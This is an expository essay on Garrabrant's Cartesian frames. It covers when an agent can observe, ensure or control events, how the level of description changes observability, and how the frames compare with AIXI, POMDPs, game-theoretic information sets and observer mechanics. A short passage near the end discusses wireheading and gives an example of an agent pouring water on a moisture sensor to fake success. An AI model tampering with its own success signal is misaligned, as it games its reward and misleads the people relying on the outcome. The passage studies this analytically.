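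On the single-world view, a consequence of φ can be lost only when φ is false. Fan and colleagues prove that if φ is true, and the agent knows whether φ and whether φ implies ψ, then it knows whether ψ, provided that the agent always considers the actual world possible. Partitions meet this condition because the cell of a world always contains that world. So the agent with the gauge can fail to know whether there is precipitation only when it isn't raining.

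If there is at least one thing an agent doesn't know, there is a test for whether it knows that φ is false. It knows this exactly when there is some χ such that it knows whether φ is true and whether φ implies χ, but doesn't know whether χ is true. For example, suppose someone who can't see the weather learns that the agent with the gauge doesn't know whether there is precipitation. She can infer that it isn't raining, because the agent would know if it were.

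Under the same condition, one can define knowing *that* in terms of knowing *whether*, since the agent knows that φ exactly when φ is true and the agent knows whether φ. Cresswell (1988) considered the corresponding question for necessity in *Necessity and contingency*. Without the condition, this definition of knowing *that* fails. Fan and colleagues compare two situations in which p is true. In the first, the agent considers only a world where p is true. In the second, it considers only a world where p is false, so it is certain and wrong. By the formal definition, the agent knows whether p in both situations, and no statement in the language of knowing whether distinguishes them. An agent described by a partition can't be wrong in this way.

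### Ensuring and controlling

Garrabrant follows his remark about observation with a similar one about action. Models of agents usually separate an agent's immediate motor outputs from everything else it can control. In a Cartesian frame, however, an agent that can ensure an event can also ensure everything that follows from it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the example of an agent that can ensure that mammoths exist, and so can also ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist.

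The remark about ensuring holds without any special reading. If a row lies wholly inside S, and T follows from S, then the row also lies wholly inside T. Ensurables are therefore closed under supersets and observables are not, so the two remarks are less alike than they look. Ensuring is better compared with observing *that* something is true, and controlling with observing *whether* it is true, since an agent that controls S also controls "not S".

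The following table compares these notions and the preventable events, which are the events that the agent has an option to guarantee will not happen. "Yes" means that the closure holds in every frame where the environment has at least one option, and "no" means that it fails in some such frame. The row for observing *that* assumes that W is finite.

| Events that the agent | "not S" | "S and T" | "S or T" | Weaker events (supersets) | Stronger events (subsets) |
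|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can observe | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| observes to hold in a given world | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| can ensure | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| can prevent | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| can control | yes | no | no | no | no |

The rows for ensuring and preventing mirror each other, because preventing an event is the same as ensuring that it doesn't happen. If the agent can prevent mammoths from existing, it can also prevent large mammoths from existing.

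Ensuring differs from observing *that* in the column for "S and T". The actual world lies in only one cell, so if that cell is inside S and inside T, it is inside "S and T". But the agent may need one row to ensure S and another to ensure T, and it can choose only one. In C₂, where the agent sees whether it rains or the sun shines, it can ensure that it has an umbrella, or that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. It can't ensure both, because both are true only if it rains.

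These two events are also controllable in C₂, so control isn't closed under "and" either. Control also isn't closed under supersets, for much the same reason that observing *whether* isn't. In C₁, the agent decides about the umbrella without seeing the weather, and it controls whether it has one. "The agent has an umbrella or it rains" follows from "the agent has an umbrella". The agent can ensure this event by taking the umbrella, but can't prevent it, since it may rain even if the agent leaves the umbrella at home.

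The same applies to whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the word she says. If the movement produces the word in every world of W, then a speaker who can ensure the movement can ensure that someone says the word. She may still not control whether anyone says it, because someone else might say it while she keeps her mouth shut.

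## How the answer depends on the description of the world

What an agent can observe also depends on how detailed the worlds are. In each column, a conditional policy has to lead to exactly the same world as a0 or a1, which is harder when the worlds contain more detail. An agent may therefore observe an event under one description but not under a more detailed one. Garrabrant's example is a machine that has to output whether a number is prime. Working out the answer heats the machine, so the example also shows what happens when inference has physical side effects.

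### From detailed worlds to coarse ones

The worlds of the umbrella model don't include the umbrella's colour. Suppose a modeller adds it, so that rain with a red umbrella and rain with a blue umbrella are different worlds. Let W be this detailed set of worlds, V the old set {ur, us, nr, ns}, and p the function from W to V that deletes the colour. Then p maps both of the new worlds with rain and an umbrella to ur.

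We turn a frame over W into a frame over V by replacing each entry a · e with p(a · e). The agent and the environment keep all their options, but any rows that become identical count as one option. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the fifth post in Garrabrant's series, the detailed worlds record whether the agent is thinking about green or red. The agent has four different options, but only two different rows remain once the modeller leaves out the thoughts.

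An event S in W corresponds to an event T in V if a detailed world is in S exactly when its coarse version is in T. Rain in W corresponds to rain in V. "The umbrella is red" corresponds to no event in V, because the coarse world ur stands for both worlds with a red umbrella and worlds with a blue one.

Garrabrant limits his result about observables to events that correspond exactly. One could instead start with any S and let T contain the coarse version of every world in S. If S is "the umbrella is red", T is {ur, us}, the weaker event "the agent has an umbrella". An agent that can ensure S can also ensure T, since ensuring that it has a red umbrella ensures that it has an umbrella. But an agent that can observe S may not be able to observe T, because an agent can observe an event without observing its weaker consequences.

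### The result in one direction

If the agent observes S in the detailed frame, it also observes the corresponding event T in the coarse frame. To prove this, take any two options a0 and a1. Since S is observable, some option a is in if(S, a0, a1). In a column where p(a · e) is in T, the world a · e is in S, so a · e = a0 · e and p(a · e) = p(a0 · e). In every other column, the same reasoning gives p(a · e) = p(a1 · e). The option a is therefore a conditional policy on T in the coarse frame.

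The argument doesn't work in reverse. If p(a · e) = p(a0 · e), the detailed worlds a · e and a0 · e may still differ in something that p deletes. So an agent can have every conditional policy it needs at the coarse level but lack some of them at the detailed level.

Ensuring and controlling don't have this asymmetry. As Garrabrant notes, an agent can ensure S in the detailed frame exactly when it can ensure T in the coarse one, and the same holds for control. Both depend only on whether the entries of a row lie in the event, which p doesn't change. Observing also depends on whether two entries are the same world, and p can map different worlds to the same one.

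Leaving out detail never lets an agent observe something it influences. If a column is mixed, meaning that one option leads into S and another leads outside it, the corresponding coarse column is mixed too, and no event with a mixed column is observable. But if no column is mixed, the event becomes observable when the coarse worlds record only whether it occurs. For example, the agent of C₁ can't see the weather. If the umbrella is deleted, so that V contains only "rain" and "sun", both rows become (rain, sun). The agent then has only one option, like the powerless bystander, and it observes whether it rains merely because the description leaves out everything it decides.

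### The prime-number example

In Garrabrant's own example, the coarse description keeps the agent's answer. The agent is a machine that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The environment has two options, a prime number or a number that isn't prime, and the first letter of each world shows which it is (P or N). The second letter shows whether the answer is accurate or inaccurate (A or I), and the third shows whether the machine is hot or cold (H or C).

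The machine can compute whether the number is prime and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It becomes hot either way. It can also give a fixed answer without thinking, which leaves it cold, or waste energy for no reason and then give a fixed answer. The table shows the resulting worlds with and without the letter for heat:

| Option | Prime | Not prime | Prime, heat ignored | Not prime, heat ignored |
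|---|---|---|---|---|
| compute and answer correctly | PAH | NAH | PA | NA |
| compute and answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH | PI | NI |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC | PA | NI |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC | PI | NA |
| waste energy and say "prime" | PAH | NIH | PA | NI |
| waste energy and say "not prime" | PIH | NAH | PI | NA |

If we ignore heat, the last two rows repeat the two before them. The four remaining rows combine either result for a prime number with either result for a number that isn't prime, just as C₂ combines either choice in rain with either choice in sun. So primality, {PA, PI}, is observable in the coarse frame.

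In the detailed frame, primality is the event {PAH, PAC, PIH, PIC}. Let a0 be "say 'prime' without thinking" and a1 be "say 'not prime' without thinking". To follow the conditional policy "a0 if the number is prime, a1 if it isn't", the machine would need an option with the row (PAC, NAC), which means answering every question correctly and staying cold. It has no such option, so primality isn't observable.

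The machine lacks other policies too. Of the 6 × 6 = 36 ordered pairs of options, exactly half have a conditional policy on primality. These are the sixteen pairs of hot options and the two pairs that combine a cold option with itself. Pairing the two different cold options, in either order, would need a machine that stays cold and is always right or always wrong. Pairing a hot option with a cold one would need a machine that heats up for only one kind of number.

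Garrabrant concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the event. A machine following a conditional policy differs internally from one following a fixed policy. Coarsely described worlds leave out this difference, so at that level the conditional policy can match a fixed policy perfectly.

In both the coarse and the detailed frame, the machine can find out whether the number is prime, since it can ensure a correct answer by computing. It can also ensure that it stays cold, by answering without thinking. But it can't ensure both, and the coarse frame has no event for this limit.

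### A machine that always runs hot

Suppose the machine gives up its two cold options and keeps the four hot ones. This variant is not part of Garrabrant's example, but his definitions settle it:

| Option | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute and answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute and answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| waste energy and say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy and say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

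The prime column contains PAH and PIH, the other column contains NAH and NIH, and the four rows give every combination of one world from each column. The machine has two fewer options than before, but primality is now observable, even though the worlds still record heat.

This result depends on the seemingly pointless options that waste energy. Without them, the hot machine would have to be always right or always wrong. It could not always say "prime", since that means answering correctly if the number is prime and incorrectly if it isn't. By wasting energy, the machine can give a fixed answer while producing as much heat as it would by computing one.

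Computation still produces heat in the four-row case, but the heat no longer prevents observation because it is the same whatever the machine does. If the machine keeps only its two cold options, it is like the agent that can't see the weather. It doesn't observe primality at either level because it can't make its answer depend on the number.

### Which details make a difference

Adding detail doesn't always destroy observables. Several detailed worlds usually reduce to the same coarse one, so Garrabrant lets the environment choose how to fill in the detail. Each of the environment's options becomes a pair of an old option and a rule that assigns a detailed world to every coarse one.

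For the coarse prime-number frame, this gives 2⁴ = 16 rules, since each of PA, PI, NA and NI may be hot or cold. There are two kinds of number, so the new frame has 2 × 16 = 32 columns. The machine's temperature now depends on the number, the answer and the environment's rule, but not on whether the machine computed. Two options with the same coarse result in a column still have the same detailed result in every column made from it, so every conditional policy still works and primality remains observable.

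More generally, an event observable at the coarse level is also observable in detail if the coarse world and the column together always determine the detailed world. The original example breaks this condition because, with a prime number, PA can be hot or cold depending on whether the machine computed before saying "prime". But a modeller could add the colour of a passer-by's coat to the umbrella worlds without affecting what the agent observes, as long as the environment alone determines the colour.

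The same problem arises for ordinary perception. Suppose the description of each umbrella world includes whether the agent looked out of the window. The agent can take the umbrella without looking, leave it at home without looking, or look first and then take it only in the rain or only in the sun. For rain to be observable, the agent would also need to be able to take the umbrella in the rain and leave it at home in the sun without looking in either case. It can't, so rain is not observable. If the agent looks every morning, even when it has already decided to take the umbrella, rain becomes observable again, as primality did for the hot machine.

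In the most detailed descriptions, each world records which option the agent took, so different options never lead to the same world. A conditional policy would have to lead to the same world as a0 in some columns and the same world as a1 in others, which would make it the same option as both. This is impossible if a0 and a1 are different, so an agent with at least two options observes only events that are certain to happen or certain not to. A modeller who wants agents to observe anything else must leave some information about their choices out of the worlds.

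### Working backwards from the closure theorem

Garrabrant's machine distinguishes only two kinds of number, but the same reasoning applies to a machine that can identify exactly which number it has. The contrapositive of the closure theorem is that if an agent can't observe a Boolean combination of several events, at least one of those events is also unobservable to it. This contrapositive and the following example are not Garrabrant's, but they use only his definitions and theorem.

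Suppose the number is 10, 11, 12 or 13, and each world records the number, the machine's answer and its heat. Then "the number is prime" is the same event as "the number is 11 or the number is 13". Suppose also that the machine can observe whether the number is 11 and whether it is 13. Let a0 be "say 'prime' and stay cold" and a1 be "say 'not prime' and stay cold". The two steps used for "rain or snow" then give the machine an option that follows a0 for 11 and 13 and a1 for 10 and 12. This option always answers correctly, and it stays cold because each of its entries comes from a0 or a1. So if the machine can't answer the question about primality without heating up, it can't observe each exact number either.

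One might have expected a different description, in which the machine sees the number at no cost and then pays for the inference to primality. To test whether a frame can represent this, suppose the machine has the two cold options with fixed answers, and can also respond to the exact number in any way it likes, but only by heating up whatever the number is. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an answer to each of the four numbers, so the machine has eighteen options in all:

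| Description and options | Observes whether the number is 11 | Observes whether the number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| heat ignored | yes | yes |
| heat recorded, all eighteen options | no | no |
| heat recorded, only the sixteen hot options | yes | yes |

Both columns give the same answers. No Cartesian frame can represent a machine that observes every exact number in this range but not whether the number is prime. Inference appears to take no resources only when the description of the world leaves them out. When the description includes them and they make primality unobservable, they also make at least one exact number unobservable.

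A machine that could condition on each exact number without heating up would be like one with a list of stored answers. It would have the cold conditional policies for 11 and for 13, and combining them takes no further calculation within the frame. The proof covers any finite range of numbers, though a real list for a large range would run into limits on storage and computation. The proof doesn't extend to all whole numbers, because there are infinitely many primes and the theorem covers only finite combinations.

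Under the definition, some machines also fail to observe the number even though they respond to it. Suppose we give the machine another cold option, repeating the number aloud. It now says "eleven" for 11 and "thirteen" for 13 without heating up. But it still has no cold option that says "prime" for 11 and "not prime" for the other numbers, so it doesn't observe whether the number is 11. Garrabrant's definition requires the machine to be able to use the number to switch between any two of its options, which is stricter than the everyday sense of seeing a number, where being able to read it aloud is enough.

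### Choosing an option in a coarse description

A description that omits the resources that inference requires can also lead to bad decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues connect levels of description to the decision theorist Leonard Savage's "problem of small worlds". A small world is a simplified version of a decision, with states, acts and outcomes that the agent knows. A large world is more detailed, perhaps so detailed that the agent lacks the concepts to consider it. The problem is that the best act in the small world may not be the best in the large world.

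The prime-number machine can illustrate this if we add probabilities and payoffs. Suppose one number in ten is prime, and the machine gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If we ignore heat, computing the answer gives 1 point and always answering "not prime" gives 0.9 on average, so computing is better. If we subtract h points for the heat that computing produces, computing gives 1 − h and always answering "not prime" still gives 0.9, so computing is better only if h is less than 0.1.

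The coarse frame correctly describes which answers the machine can give, but it doesn't distinguish policies by how much heat they produce. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the philosopher James Joyce's approach to Savage's problem, which focuses on how to refine a decision problem. Here, the modeller would add heat to the description before comparing the options.

### A display that may be faulty

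A modeller can also change what an agent observes by adding possibilities that the description left out. Suppose an agent decides whether to take its umbrella by looking at a weather display that shows "rain" or "sun". Each world records the display as well as the umbrella and the weather, unlike in the earlier example of the camera with wrong readings, where the worlds didn't record the reading. Garrabrant doesn't work through this example himself, so the analysis again applies his definitions.

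If no world in W has a faulty display, the display shows "rain" in exactly the worlds where it rains, so "the display shows 'rain'" and "it rains" are the same event. An agent that can condition on the display therefore observes the weather without any inference.

Now add worlds in which the display is wrong. W has eight worlds and therefore 2⁸ = 256 events. The agent can still respond only to the display, so it has the same four policies as the agent with the camera. To observe an event, it would need to be able to take an umbrella exactly when that event holds:

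| Event | When the agent would have to take an umbrella | Observable? |
|---|---|---|
| the display says "rain" | whenever the display says "rain" | yes |
| it rains | in all rain, even if the display says "sun" | no |
| the display is right | in rain if it says "rain", in sun if it says "sun" | no |
| it rains or the display is wrong | always, except in sun when it says "sun" | no |

Only four of the 256 events are observable: "the display says rain", "the display says sun", the empty event and W. The agent can't observe whether the display is working.

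Before we added the faults, "the display shows rain" implied that it rains. Now it implies only weaker claims, such as "it rains or the display is wrong". As with the gauge and precipitation, the agent sometimes observes *that* this claim is true but can't observe *whether* it is.

As with the camera, a modeller can instead assume that the faults never happen, by keeping the faulty worlds in W but removing every column that leads to them. Both events are then observable, because observability depends only on the worlds that the agent and the environment can bring about. Rain still doesn't follow from "the display says rain", because logical consequence depends on all the worlds in W, including the faulty ones.

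The modeller could add further errors, such as the agent sometimes misreading a working display. If the agent can respond only to what it seems to see, then it can no longer observe whether the display shows "rain". It can observe only whether the display seems to show "rain", provided that the description of each world includes how the display looks to the agent.

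## Models that begin with a percept

In a Cartesian frame, an agent whose weather display may be faulty can observe what the display shows but not what the weather is. Many other models of agents distinguish from the start between a signal, called the percept, and whatever the agent concludes from it.

### AIXI and its history

In each cycle t, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI outputs an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. It chooses each action based only on its past actions and percepts.

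AIXI draws its inferences by comparing programs. It considers every program that could play the part of the environment, reading actions and printing percepts. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops any program that would have printed something other than the actual percepts. If only two programs remained, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter would have four times the weight of the longer, or 80% of the total. With m as the last cycle, AIXI's choice in cycle t is

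aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the final sum covers every program q that prints e₁…eₘ when it reads a₁…aₘ. The formula adds up the rewards in each possible future, weights them by the programs that predict that future, and assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions in the same way. No computer can evaluate it exactly.

Suppose AIXI's observations are images from the umbrella agent's camera. The event "it rains" appears nowhere in the history or in the formula. Of the programs still consistent with the history, one might simulate clouds and another a neighbour with a garden hose. If AIXI has any belief about the weather, that belief is the way the weight is divided among such programs.

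*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares AIXI to a Cartesian soul because a sharp line separates AIXI from its environment. Garrabrant's frames also have a line between agent and environment, but he treats it as one of many ways to divide the world.

### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), unlike AIXI, has a fixed list of states that the world might be in. It also has actions, percepts, rewards and two sets of probabilities. T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′, and O(y | x′, a) is the probability of percept y when action a has led to x′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent receives y but not x′.

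The agent keeps a belief state b, which assigns a probability to each state. After it takes action a and receives percept y, its new belief state is

b′(x′) = O(y | x′, a) · Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x) / N.

The sum gives the probability of the next state based on the old beliefs. The agent multiplies this by the probability of the percept in that state, then divides by N, the total of these products over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

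Suppose the chance of rain is 30%, and a sensor gives the right reading 90% of the time in any weather. The weather doesn't change while the agent checks the sensor, so the sum equals the old probability, 30%.

| Reading | Rain, with this reading | Dry, with this reading | Chance of rain after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79% |
| "dry" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 5% |

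The chance of rain after a reading of "rain" is below 90% because dry days are more common than rainy ones, which gives the sensor more opportunities for false alarms. If a second sensor with independent errors also shows "rain", the chance rises to 0.243 / 0.25, or about 97%.

After the first reading, the agent is certain of the reading and 79% confident that it is raining. Any event that follows from rain, such as precipitation, has a probability of at least 79%, because the event includes every state with rain. The agent's beliefs therefore conform to logical consequence without any further step. These consequences are part of the belief state, not the percept, which is still only the word "rain".

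### Information sets and influence diagrams

In an extensive-form game, an information set is a group of points in the game tree that a player can't tell apart when it is her turn. Giacomo Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines a strategy as a list of choices, one for each of the player's information sets.

In this form, the rain sensor example starts with a chance move that determines the weather and whether the sensor is right. The agent might then have to decide about its umbrella at any of four points. Rain with a right reading and dry weather with a wrong one form one information set, since the sensor shows "rain" at both points. The other two points form a second information set. The agent has two actions at each set, so it has 2 × 2 = 4 strategies.

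An information set is a set of possibilities, like a cell of a partition, and contains no pixels or words. Whatever holds at all of its points follows from it. Game theorists still distinguish what a player receives from what she makes of it. *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures* (Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni, 2019) describes information sets as the stock of information objectively given to a player, whatever her cognitive abilities. It treats those abilities as personal features, not as part of the rules of the game. If a player needs to know how likely each point in an information set is, the theorist adds those beliefs separately.

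An influence diagram represents a decision as a graph, with nodes for chance events, decisions and values. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent learns before deciding. In the umbrella diagram, arrows run from the weather to the sensor's reading and from the reading to the decision, but not directly from the weather to the decision. Suppose the possible readings are "rain", "snow" and "dry", and we add a node for "the reading is 'rain' or 'snow'", with its own arrow into the decision. The agent gains no new policies, because a policy that can depend on the reading can already depend on anything one can work out from it.

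### Translating a percept into observables

The same point holds for a class of percept models. The proof uses only Garrabrant's definitions and the lemma that an observable event has no mixed columns.

Let X be a set of states, and let f be a fixed function that gives the percept f(x) in each state x. The agent has a set B of at least two actions, and its options are all the functions from percepts to actions. The environment's options are the states. If the agent follows the function g in state x, it receives f(x) and does g(f(x)). Each possible world records the state and the action, so

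g · x = (x, g(f(x))).

The percept decides an event T if any two worlds with the same percept are either both in T or both outside it. The observables of this frame are exactly the events that the percept decides.

Suppose first that the percept determines whether T holds, and take any two options g0 and g1. Let g be the function that equals g0 on percepts that imply T and g1 on all others. The agent has every function from percepts to actions, so g is one of its options. It leads to the same world as g0 whenever T holds and to the same world as g1 whenever T doesn't, so T is observable.

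Suppose that T is observable. The agent can choose any action b whatever it perceives, so the column for each state x contains (x, b) for every b. By the lemma, these worlds are all in T or all outside it, so T depends only on the state. If the percept did not decide T, there would be two states x and x′ with the same percept y, such that T holds in x but not in x′. Let g0 be "always do b0" and g1 be "always do b1", where b0 and b1 are different actions. A conditional policy g on T would need g(y) to be b0 because of x and b1 because of x′. This is impossible, so the percept decides T.

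The gauge that doesn't distinguish snow from sun is an example. The states are rain, snow and sun, and f maps rain to "rain" and both snow and sun to "no rain". There are 2² = 4 functions from the two percepts to the two actions, and these are the rows of frame D. The percept determines whether it is raining but not whether there is precipitation.

When the agent's policies are unrestricted, the agent can condition on the same things in a percept model as in a Cartesian frame. If the percept is a camera image, the agent can observe whether the top left pixel is dark, whether most of the pixels are dark, and whether the image is one of the thousand that a meteorologist would label "drizzle". The agent can observe whether it is raining only if no image appears both in rain and in dry weather.

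The result assumes that the agent has more than one action and can follow all of the functions. With only one action, an agent observes every event, like the powerless bystander. If it can't follow some of the functions, perhaps because it can't compute them in time, it may observe fewer events than its percept determines. AIXI and agents in POMDPs make many decisions, so for them the result covers one decision at a time, with the earlier history held fixed.

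The result also covers the faulty display if the modeller includes the display's errors in the state. The weather and the error together determine the reading, so the reading is again a fixed function of the state.

### What the frame leaves out

The translation keeps the groups of states that share a percept but loses the percept's label and format. If the sensor displayed 1 and 0 in place of "rain" and "dry", the agent would have the same rows. The same is true of any recoding that gives different percepts different codes, such as lossless image compression. Such changes can affect AIXI, because a new format can change which programs are short, and so how much weight they have.

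The frame also leaves out how reliable the signal is. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs the agent 2 points and getting wet costs 10. With a 30% chance of rain, never carrying an umbrella costs 3 points a day on average, and always carrying one costs 2. The agent could also carry an umbrella only when the sensor shows "rain":

| Accuracy | Cost of carrying | Cost of getting wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
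| 90% | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 2 × 0.46 = 0.92 | 10 × 0.12 = 1.20 | 2.12 |

Following the 90% sensor halves the agent's costs. An agent with the 60% sensor does better to ignore it and always carry an umbrella. But the two agents have the same frame. A modeller could calculate these numbers from the matrix by adding probabilities for the columns and costs for the worlds, but the observables would still be the same for both sensors.

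A third difference concerns the agent's goals. AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so by construction its goal is about its inputs. A commenter on the last post of Garrabrant's series contrasts such goals with goals about the state of the world, using the example of wireheading, in which an agent produces the signal of success without succeeding. The commenter wouldn't want to wirehead into believing their goals had been achieved, and concludes that those goals are about the world. Someone whose only goal is to be happy all the time wouldn't object to wireheading. The commenter hopes Cartesian frames can help make this distinction precise, but isn't sure they can.

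A small example shows the difficulty. On a dry day, an agent looks after a garden that has a moisture sensor:

| Option | Garden | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| water the garden | wet | "wet" |
| pour water on the sensor | dry | "wet" |
| do nothing | dry | "dry" |

An agent that wants a reading of "wet" can take either of the first two options, but one that wants a wet garden must take the first. A frame can represent both goals, since "the reading is 'wet'" and "the garden is wet" are both events. But nothing in the matrix marks the reading as the agent's input. If the worlds included only the state of the garden, the last two rows would be the same, and no event would represent the goal about the reading.

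Looking for observables would not identify the reading as an input, because this agent controls the reading and an agent can't observe what it controls. An agent can tamper with a signal only if it has some influence over it, so observability leaves out exactly the inputs that matter for wireheading.

### Where the sensor ends

In return, the modeller doesn't have to decide where the sensor ends. Light passes through a lens to a chip, the chip's readings become an image file, and the file goes into the agent's memory. In a percept model, the modeller has to choose one of these stages as the percept. If no stage loses information, every choice gives the same frame, because a policy that depends on one stage corresponds to a policy that depends on any other.

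The choice does matter if information is lost on the way. Suppose the chip distinguishes 256 levels of brightness but the file keeps only 16. If a modeller treats the chip's readings as the percept and allows every function of them as a policy, the model will include policies that the agent can't follow. In a Cartesian frame, the modeller lists only the policies that the agent can follow. Garrabrant's *Introduction* expresses the hope that less rigid notions of action and observation will cope better with cases where the usual boundaries are unclear.

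But the modeller still has to know which rows to include. For a camera connected to a computer, the easiest way to find out is probably to identify what the camera delivers and list the functions of it. The frame is more useful for an agent like a company, where it may be clearer which policies are possible than which part is the sensor.

### Information in a table of strategies

Game theorists had already tried to recover information from a table of strategies. The reduced normal form of a game treats two of a player's strategies as one if they give every player the same payoffs whatever the opponents do. Games with different information sets can therefore have the same reduced normal form. This is a problem for anyone who thinks both that information sets matter and that the reduced normal form contains everything relevant. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (Mailath, Swinkels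 and Samuelson, 1993) identifies a property of information sets, strategic independence, that is preserved in the reduced normal form, and uses it to define "normal form information sets".

*Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) describes these sets as capturing situations in which players can make certain decisions as if they knew that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. "As if they knew" can be expressed as a condition on a matrix, given a set of columns and a group of the player's rows. For any two rows r and s in the group, the group must also contain a row with the same entries as r in those columns and the same entries as s in all the others.

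This is close to Garrabrant's condition for observing an event, but there are two differences. His condition covers all of the agent's rows, not just a group of them, and it concerns worlds instead of columns. A short game from Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, shows how both matter. Player 1 stops or continues. If he continues, player 2 stops or continues, and if she continues, player 1 chooses again. The game has four possible courses, ω₁ to ω₄, which we can treat as possible worlds:

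| Player 1 | Player 2 would stop | Player 2 would continue |
|---|---|---|
| stop at once | ω₁ | ω₁ |
| continue, then stop | ω₂ | ω₃ |
| continue both times | ω₂ | ω₄ |

At his second turn, player 1 knows that player 2 has continued. The matrix condition shows this because the last two rows have the same entry in the first column. For any two rows chosen from this pair, the pair therefore contains a row that matches one of them in the second column and the other in the first.

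By Garrabrant's definition, player 1 observes only the empty event and W. The world ω₁ is in both columns, and an observable event can't contain only part of a column. So an observable event that contains ω₁ contains every world, and one that doesn't is empty. If player 1 commits to continuing on his first turn, the top row disappears. One column then contains only ω₂, the other contains ω₃ and ω₄, and player 1 observes whether player 2 continues. His knowledge at his second turn is therefore missing from the frame for the whole game, but it appears in the frame for an agent that is certain to get a second turn if player 2 continues.

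Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use this game to prove that a reduced table of this kind may not be the normal form of any game tree. In a tree with exactly this normal form, player 2 would have two strategies and player 1 three, so each could have a real decision at only one point. If player 1 moved first and only one of his choices led to player 2, the results of his other two choices wouldn't depend on her, so two rows would each have the same entry in both columns. Only one row does. If player 2 moved first, one of her choices would have the same result whatever player 1 did, so one column would have the same entry in every row. Neither column does. The tree would also have exactly four possible courses, which rules out the other arrangements.

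The original tree has two versions of "stop at once", which differ only in what player 1 would do at a turn he never reaches. The reduced table merges them, just as Garrabrant and colleagues merge duplicate rows in a frame. Rebuilding the tree would require knowing about that merger. Mailath and his co-authors report a related limit in a discussion-paper version of their 1994 article. They define when a game tree represents all the normal form information sets of a table, show that some tables have no such tree, and give an algorithm that finds one when it exists.

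These results limit what Garrabrant could hope to recover about the tree as a whole from an unlabelled matrix, but many facts about what the agent can condition on can still be determined from it.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's result also gives a reason to fill the table with worlds rather than payoffs. Two strategies may have the same payoff because they lead to the same course of events, or because the players like two different courses equally. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver rates both the seaside road and the highway at 5 in cloudy weather, so a table of ratings doesn't distinguish the two drives.

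Unawareness further limits what an agent can infer. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2023, last revised April 2026), Schipper studies games in which players may not have thought of some of the possible moves. In one example, Rowena chooses whether to tell Colin about an action M before they both move. If she doesn't, Colin's information set belongs to a smaller game tree that contains neither M nor her choice about telling him, so he can't conclude that she kept quiet.

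In a similar game without unawareness, Rowena's first move determines whether M is available, and Colin can tell which move she made. Shimoji and Watson showed in 1998 that for ordinary games like this, one can reproduce some sophisticated reasoning about the tree by eliminating strategies from the table, using normal form information sets. Schipper argues that this result cannot be obtained once players can be unaware of moves, because an information set must then also encode what the player is aware of, which depends on the tree.

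### Observers that go beyond their percepts

In all these models, the percept limits what the agent can be sure of. Bennett, Hoffman and Prakash developed a theory of perception, observer mechanics, in which an observer reaches conclusions that its percept doesn't guarantee. In *Definition of Observer*, a chapter of their book, they write that an observer's "premises do not, in general, logically imply the conclusions".

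Their observer has six parts:

- X, a space of configurations, which are possible facts about the thing perceived;
- Y, a space of premises, which play the part of percepts;
- π, a function that gives a premise for each configuration;
- E, a set of distinguished configurations, the ones the observer looks for;
- S, the premises that configurations in E produce;
- η, which gives a probability distribution over configurations for each premise in S.

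The observer receives π(x) but not x. If π(x) isn't in S, the observer decides that x isn't in E and does nothing more. If π(x) is in S, it decides that x is in E, and η gives its guess about x as a probability distribution over the configurations in E that fit the premise π(x).

Suppose the configurations are light rain, heavy rain, a clear sky and a hose spraying the lens. Both kinds of rain and the hose produce a wet image, and the clear sky produces a clear one. E contains light rain and heavy rain, so S contains only the wet image. For that image, η might give light rain 70% and heavy rain 30%. It gives the hose no probability, even though the hose produces the same image, so the observer is certain that it is raining whenever the hose sprays the lens.

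Bennett, Hoffman and Prakash call the hose a false target, a configuration outside E that produces a premise in S. Their observers never miss a configuration in E, but false targets can fool them. A POMDP agent that initially gave the hose a small probability would still give it some probability after seeing the wet image. The observer is like a modeller who leaves the hose out of the set of possible worlds, except that the theory still includes the hose among the configurations and can represent the error.

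Their examples come from human vision. When people watch certain patterns of moving dots on a flat screen, they see a solid object turning in space, even with one eye closed. To explain this, Shimon Ullman proposed in 1979 that if the movement has a unique interpretation as a rigid body, people should interpret it that way. The dots on the screen don't entail that any such body exists, and in the experiments there is none.

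Noise adds a separate uncertainty about which premise the observer has received. Bennett, Hoffman and Prakash represent a noisy premise as a probability distribution over Y. If the image is wet with probability 0.9 and clear with probability 0.1, then with probability 0.9 the observer interprets it as rain, still 70% light and 30% heavy, and with probability 0.1 it reaches no interpretation. The observer still assigns the hose zero probability, so noise doesn't make it any less certain that a wet image means rain.

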